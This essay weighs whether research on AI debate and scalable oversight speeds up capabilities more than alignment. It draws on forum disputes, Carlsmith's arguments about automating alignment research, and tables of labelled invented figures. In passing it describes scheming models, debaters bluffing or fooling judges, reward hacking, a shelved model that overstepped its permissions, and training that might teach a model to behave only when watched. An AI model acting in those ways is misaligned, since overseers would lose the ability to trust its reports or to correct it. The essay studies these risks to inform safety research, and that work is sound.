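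Debate would most resemble RLHF if it provided a usable reward for training models on hard-to-check tasks, where developers again lack a good method. The gain in capabilities could then be large, and RLHF's history suggests it might reach products before researchers know whether debate works on more capable systems. But unlike RLHF's early commercial success, this gain would depend on better oversight.

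## Would AI companies develop these methods anyway?

AI companies would probably develop the parts of debate that make models more useful, because they can sell those models. They have less reason to test whether debate still works when a model is trying to deceive its judge. If so, safety researchers who work on debate add little to capabilities, but some research on debate's reliability may not happen without them.

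The argument that someone else would do the research anyway is called replaceability. People have used it both to defend and to attack oversight research.

### A dispute over supervising what people can't judge

Alignment researchers argued about this online in January 2023. The critic who began the exchange used a common example, an AI system that works as a chief executive. Hardly anyone could tell whether its decisions were wise, so its developers would need scalable oversight to train it. The critic thought nobody should try to build such a system. Instead, the critic wanted developers to make AI reliable at simpler tasks that people can judge for themselves, and wanted broad agreement against going further. On this view, a method for training AI on harder tasks is mostly capabilities research.

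The critic was even more worried that the safety argument is circular. If people rely on an AI assistant to tell them whether a system is safe, they first need to know that the assistant is safe. Debate avoids part of this problem because the judge doesn't have to trust either debater. But the judge still has to trust that the debaters are really opposing each other, because two debaters that had learned to hide the same things from people would seem honest.

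The critic did see a use for oversight on simpler tasks. Developers could have people assess a system twice, once with AI help and once without, and deploy it only if people judged it safe both times. Debate could then block a system, but it couldn't get one approved that people would have rejected on their own. It would therefore do little for capabilities, but it also wouldn't help with work that people can't judge.

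Another participant doubted that sticking to simple tasks would avoid the problem. Human judgements are expensive, so a model would have to learn more from each one, and learning more from less data is also a capability gain. This participant thought that nearly all safety research involving real models advances capabilities to some extent, and wanted researchers to admit this and plan for it. The critic largely agreed, but still wanted the field to do less ambitious work properly before attempting the most ambitious.

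The restraint the critic hoped for hasn't happened. By 2026, alignment researchers were estimating how much AI systems speed up AI research, and one estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview sped it up about 1.6 times. Companies are already using AI for work that is hard to judge. A safety researcher who avoids oversight research is therefore unlikely to prevent such use, and may only leave it less well supervised.

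### Is a more useful model of the same size safer?

A defender of oversight research replied that the main danger comes from building larger models. If companies keep building them but can only train them on measurable real-world results, the models will become very good at manipulating the measurements. Leaving the models untrained wouldn't be safe either, because anyone who later trained one to act could cause a catastrophe. The defender would prefer an agreement not to build such capable models, but thought it very plausible that, until there is one, making a model of a given size more useful would reduce risk.

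Better training lets a smaller model reach the level of competence a job requires. Some safety researchers believe that a smaller model is less likely to scheme (pretend to share its developers' goals while working against them) than a larger model of equal competence. If debate let a company use a smaller model to check safety research, that would be a real gain.

But this only works if the company stops once its model can do the job. A company that competes on performance will train the largest model it can afford and use debate as well. Its model will then be as large as it would have been without debate, but more capable, and the company may have more revenue to spend on the next one.

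The argument was also stronger in 2023. Since then, reinforcement learning on top of a finished language model has become a major source of progress, a point Li and colleagues make about training with verifiable rewards. If dangerous abilities can come from that stage too, improving a model's training could be harmful even if its size stays the same.

Participants also disagreed about how much of the danger depends on training. The critic thought developers who avoided reinforcement learning and similar methods might not get AI agents for a long time. Someone objected that a model that only answers questions is easy to turn into an agent. A simple program prompts it for the action that would best achieve some goal, carries out that action, feeds back the result and repeats. The critic conceded that, if so, someone else would build the agents.

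A later discussion between two safety researchers showed how much the expected safety benefit can overlap with the capability gain. One thought the most important reason to work on oversight is that models trained on faulty rewards are less useful. This researcher expected obvious cheating to appear in weaker models first and warn people, and didn't think better rewards would reduce scheming very much. The other thought better rewards could reduce it a lot.

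Both considered whether debate could produce better monitors, which are models that watch other models for dangerous behaviour. One objected that developers train monitors on made-up dangerous actions, so they already know the right answers and don't need a debate. The other replied that some of these actions turn out to be harmless, and that debate could correct their labels so that the monitor raises fewer false alarms. Developers could also use debate to train a model to reason well in general, then ask it to monitor. That would help safety, but the same model could do many other jobs.

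### What follows if somebody else would do it

A third participant in the 2023 exchange argued that safety researchers have no reason to take on oversight research now, given its large side effects, because capabilities researchers will do it anyway. Once models are competent enough, capabilities researchers will have strong incentives to train them beyond human level, and finding ways to do so will be their main task. The participant would have made an exception for superhuman supervision of specific matters of human values, such as people's wellbeing.

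*Reflections on the feasibility of scalable oversight*, written in the same year, starts from a similar premise and reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that much can go wrong with oversight based on RLHF, and that some of the risks will remain unless tools for inspecting models improve greatly. But it concludes that this kind of oversight is probably worth making safer, since all the large safety organisations already use it in some form.

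If companies would develop debate anyway, safety researchers do less harm by working on it, but also less good, and neither side can count only one of these effects. The invented numbers below use the earlier measure of months gained for oversight minus months lost to capability.

| | Nobody else would do the work | Companies would do three quarters of it | Companies would do 90% of the capability part and 40% of the oversight part |
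|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight brought forward | 2 months | 0.5 months | 1.2 months |
| Capability brought forward | 3 months | 0.75 months | 0.3 months |
| Net gain | −1 month | −0.25 months | +0.9 months |

If companies would have done the same share of the project's capability work and oversight work anyway, the project matters less but is still harmful. It becomes beneficial only if they would have done a much larger share of the capability work than of the oversight work. So the argument that companies would do it anyway can't justify debate research unless its defenders also show that companies would leave out something that matters for safety.

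Even in the case described in the last column, safety researchers might have had more effect by working on something else. This is the strongest version of the third participant's argument, because it doesn't depend on debate research doing any harm.

The premise can also fail as research proceeds. The third participant expected companies to take up the problem when it becomes tractable, but safety researchers may be the ones who make it tractable, as they did with RLHF. The critic who started the exchange urged extreme caution about replaceability for a related reason. At some points, one person's decision suddenly has a large effect on what others consider acceptable, and these points come at different times for different kinds of research. Almost anyone with access to two models can run another experiment on prompted debates, but few groups can train a large model by debate. If one of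 them publishes a working recipe, nobody can assume that another group would have published it the same month.

People sometimes defend dual-use research by arguing that companies spend so much on capabilities that a few safety researchers can't add anything. A critic of such research noticed that the same people often call progress on hard-to-check tasks tractable and neglected. If that is true, and such progress overlaps with capabilities, then companies haven't found all the easy improvements. This argument is stronger for hard-to-check tasks than for mathematics, where debate raised peak accuracy by about two points in Kenton and colleagues' experiment and there is plausibly little left to find.

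### What companies would leave out

Companies will want cheap oversight. People more often lack the time to understand an AI system's actions than the ability, though many discussions of debate imagine a system whose actions nobody could ever understand. An experienced programmer can find out whether an AI system has added a security hole to a program by reading the code and the tests and following what the system did. But no company can afford to have programmers do this for every change that thousands of agents make. A method that gives the same accuracy for less human time saves money and shortens the time agents sit idle waiting for review.

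AI companies will also want their models to perform as well as possible. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk, presents scalable oversight as a way to elicit a model's full capabilities on "ambiguous, fuzzy tasks", such as deciding whether a statement is true or whether an agent harmed someone during a long series of actions. Ordinary human ratings are enough while such judgements are easy, but eventually the judgements will become too hard for them. Scalable oversight, described this way, fits the goals of both safety teams and product teams.

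For safety, oversight also needs to hold up against a model that is trying to defeat it. Companies have a strong incentive to fix errors that customers notice, but a weaker one to look for a model that almost always behaves well and deceives its supervisors on the few occasions when it matters. Such a model sells as well as an honest one until something goes wrong. One alignment researcher who supports work on oversight therefore puts the most value on studies in which the AI system does its best to subvert the process, on catching reward hacking that human reviewers would miss, and on improving output on conceptual questions. Of the three, companies have the least commercial incentive to pursue the subversion studies.

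The same probably holds for theory. Whether an honest debater needs exponentially more computing power than a liar matters for a safety case, but a company can improve its product without knowing the answer. Studies with human judges are slow and expensive, and a developer that trains with an AI judge can skip them.

Companies haven't entirely neglected these things, though. In Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, people who answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without it. Google DeepMind's debate experiments tracked how well the judge told right solutions from wrong ones, which a team interested only in accuracy wouldn't have needed to do. The large AI companies employ people who care about safety, so commercial incentives alone don't predict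 what the companies will study. But those incentives do suggest which projects they would cut first if money or time ran short.

### Who works on debate now

AI companies did much of the early work on debate and still run some of the largest experiments. The method began at OpenAI, Anthropic trained debaters in 2023, and Google DeepMind has since used debate to train models of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. In 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to build an AI system that could do alignment research. Its plan, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, relied on AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems where people would find this difficult. thezvi found little hope for the plan among people who thought alignment was hard, but warned that his sample was biased.

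One participant in the 2023 exchange complained that the safety teams with enough computing power focused mostly on this area. Around the same time, someone else wondered whether independent researchers had moved away from debate because OpenAI and DeepMind were already working on it. If so, the companies were displacing outside research.

Much of the research outside the companies addresses what they might leave out. The government-funded UK AI Security Institute works on the theory of debate and on safety cases. Researchers at New York University ran the longest debates between people. In *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking*, Yoav, Juan V and colleagues (2025) studied whether oversight survives when a model has an incentive to cheat. They began in MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, and received money from EA Funds, a charitable fund associated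 with effective altruism. Their mentor, Julian Michael, also worked on the New York University debates and on training debaters by self-play. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, has asked for proposals for empirical alignment research more generally.

Given this division, a funder who wants to support work that companies wouldn't do is more likely to succeed by paying people to break debate protocols or test them with human judges. Another experiment on using debate to raise a model's score would mostly duplicate what companies can do better.

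### Does alignment research need debate more?

The strongest argument that debate helps alignment more than capabilities is that alignment research may have to be automated. AI systems may soon do much of the work of improving AI. If they can't also do alignment research, safety will depend on a small number of human researchers working much more slowly than the systems that advance capabilities. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks this would likely lead to disaster, unless safety turns out to need little work or companies slow down a lot. He therefore wants developers to aim first for an AI system that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

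To automate any kind of work, developers need to tell good work from bad, both to train the AI and to notice when it fails. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people do this:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | An exact score | Predicting internet text more accurately |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and sometimes proofs | Most of biology and physics, and much of alignment research |
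| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing about it | Philosophy, forecasting the long-term future, some alignment research |

Capabilities researchers can measure much of their progress exactly. Some alignment researchers can too, for example by measuring how often a model flatters users or cheats. But nobody can score a new theory of how AI systems might deceive people, or score an overall plan for building superintelligence safely before the plan has to work. Irving and colleagues' original debate proposal is one of Carlsmith's examples of conceptual alignment research, because in 2018 nobody could test it on models that argue in words. If alignment most lacks this kind of work, better supervision of hard-to-check tasks should help alignment more than capabilities.

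How much more depends on how the parts of a research project fit together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI can already do 80 per cent of the work in capabilities research and 40 per cent in alignment research, because the rest is too hard to check. Better oversight then lets it do half of the remaining work in both fields. If the AI's share takes no time at all, the project runs at this speed compared with people working alone:

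speed = 1 ÷ (share of the work that people still do)

| | Capabilities research | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Share that AI can do, before and after | 80% → 90% | 40% → 70% |
| Speed of the whole project, before and after | 5× → 10× | 1.7× → 3.3× |

Both fields double in speed, so capabilities research is still three times as fast as alignment research, even though the share of work that AI can do rises three times as much in alignment. The speedup also leaves less time for everything that AI doesn't speed up, such as negotiating a treaty. For alignment to catch up, debate would have to remove a larger fraction of the obstacles in alignment research than in capabilities research, or alignment researchers would have to be able to make progress without finishing the parts they can't check.

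Carlsmith gives some reason to expect the second. He thinks that most of the work needed for a good automated alignment researcher is empirical, and that people can evaluate it about as well as they evaluate physics or biology. Automated researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments on debate and other forms of oversight, including ideas no human has had, and use what they learn to check conceptual work. He admits that these experiments are hardest in areas like philosophy, where there are no known correct answers to compare against and experts disagree about which work is good.

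People already evaluate conceptual research by arguing about it, but they have argued about philosophy for centuries without settling most of it, so hearing better arguments through AI debate may not be enough. Carlsmith also doubts that a large team of average crowd workers could evaluate a new piece of string theory, even if they divided it into small tasks and heard AI systems debate it. He thinks judging AI work at the level of top human experts is much easier than judging superhuman work. But even with expert-level work, we lack important evidence that we usually have with human colleagues, namely good reason to believe they are trying to get things right.

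### The same skills are worth money

Carlsmith argues that capabilities research, like alignment research, depends on choosing experiments, interpreting surprising results and having good taste in ideas, which nobody can score exactly. This complicates the argument so far, which assumes that capabilities researchers mostly have scores to guide them. A company that asks an AI system for a plan to build more powerful AI might get one that appeals to the company's mistaken beliefs. He calls scalable oversight "clearly central to capabilities research as well" when people can't evaluate the work directly.

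Carlsmith's examples from outside AI research include product design, business strategy and new approaches to curing cancer. A company can eventually judge a strategy by its profits, but a developer training an AI can't wait years for each reward. The commercial value of solving this problem is enormous. Carlsmith finds that partly reassuring, because alignment researchers will be able to use whatever companies develop. But the solutions may arrive too late, after AI has begun to speed up its own development, and companies may accept a rate of error in product design that would be dangerous in alignment research.

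The tasks of an automated alignment researcher overlap with ordinary engineering. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, then at OpenAI, divided them into two groups. The first looks like the engineering people would do if they only wanted more capable AI, such as writing and running experiments and examining the results. The second includes larger questions, such as which experiments would improve oversight. An AI system that could do the first group of tasks well would be just as useful to a capabilities team.

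Researchers were still arguing about this in 2026. One thought the field had done too little to improve AI at conceptual tasks that are extremely hard to check, in ways that help safety more than capabilities. They estimated that perhaps a third of the risk comes from scheming systems that appear before AI makes human researchers obsolete, and two thirds comes later. They still recommended about one and a half times as much effort on the earlier problem, because it is much harder to work on the later one without also advancing capabilities. Another researcher disagreed about the priorities, arguing that the later problem offers many more things to try, though the work blends into general capabilities research and is socially awkward for safety researchers.

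One sceptic thought that AI is bad at alignment research and at AI development for much the same reasons, including poor judgement and unreliable reasoning about questions with no known answer. Improvements may also spread further than their inventors intend. For example, asking a model to think step by step looked like a harmless way to get it to reflect, but it helped lead to reasoning models. The sceptic added that a lack of skill probably isn't the main obstacle to letting AI do alignment research, because people would also have to trust it. A more skilled model would still be hard to trust if it flattered its users and hid its mistakes.

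This last objection applies less to debate than to other ways of improving models' reasoning. Training on philosophy problems might make a model better at philosophy without giving anyone a reason to trust it, whereas debate is supposed to improve both the model's work and the judge's ability to check it. But debate only has this advantage if the judge gets better at recognising errors. In training runs where the model improved while the judge got worse, debate would be no different from other capabilities research.

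### When misalignment blocks a release

Safety research can also affect how much AI people use, even if it doesn't make any model more capable. For example, a company about to release a new model might shelve it after internal tests show that the model doesn't reliably stay within its permissions.

If better oversight in training had fixed this, the company would have released the model, and millions of people could have used abilities that instead stayed inside the company. The fix would have added a lot to AI's effect on the world and to the company's revenue without making AI any more capable.

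A release like this would be good if the fix really kept the model within its limits. The public would get a useful system, and the company would have less reason to regret releasing it. But if training only taught the model to stay within its limits whenever a judge might be looking, the model would still be dangerous, and the company would no longer see the behavior that had warned it. That would be worse than having no fix, because without one the model would have stayed shelved instead of acting for the public.

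If a company can't sell a model because it is misaligned, it has a strong commercial reason to fix the problem. Companies will therefore work on misalignment that shows up in tests, even without outside help. They have less commercial reason to look for misalignment that the tests miss, because it doesn't delay any product, and oversight research that can find it may even prevent a release.

### Choices that shift the balance

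Debate researchers can change how much their work advances alignment relative to capabilities, partly through their choice of tasks. If they run an experiment on mathematics problems and withhold the answer key from training, debate can't produce a model much better than the company could have trained with the key, but the researchers still learn whether the judge resists manipulation. Work on hard-to-check tasks gives better information about the cases that matter but is also much more useful to a capabilities team, so it makes sense to do it after serious attempts to break debate on tasks with known answers have failed.

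For those later experiments, researchers could choose subjects such as finding flaws in safety arguments and avoid subjects such as designing more powerful models. The benefit may be modest, because a model that learns to criticise one kind of argument may get better at criticising all kinds. Using small models limits the damage further, but the results may not apply to large ones.

Researchers also have to decide whether to release the trained debaters' weights. Doing so would give everyone the debaters' skills, including any skill at bluffing, without the expense of repeating the training from a published method. Outside researchers need access to the models to look for weaknesses, but a developer could provide it on its own servers. The generator and the critic shared weights in the DeepMind experiments, so anyone who released the generator would also release the critic and its skill at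 bluffing. Separate weights would let a company release the generator and keep the critic for supervision.

Deciding what to publish is harder. Proofs, studies of human judges and descriptions of how debaters fooled a judge mainly help people who want reliable oversight. Details that make training work, such as the lower learning rate and the limits on the length of the critic's output that Google DeepMind published, are more useful for building better models. But other researchers need these details to check the results, and withholding them wouldn't keep them from the capabilities teams most likely to use them, since those teams often work for the same company.

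Secrecy also harms safety. Daniel Tan, writing on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, suspected that AI companies have accumulated alignment findings that they can never publish because the findings are too close to commercial secrets about training. If he is right, the companies get the capability gains from this research, while safety researchers elsewhere have to rediscover the alignment findings themselves.

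The sceptic of dual-use research wanted people who do it to invite others to criticise their plans, in public where that is safe, and to commit in advance to rules for handling dangerous results. For debate, such rules could say which results would lead a team to withhold its training recipe, such as a large gain on hard-to-check tasks together with a judge that gets worse at spotting errors. The team would have to write the rules down before the experiment, because an impressive result would give it a strong reason to publish.
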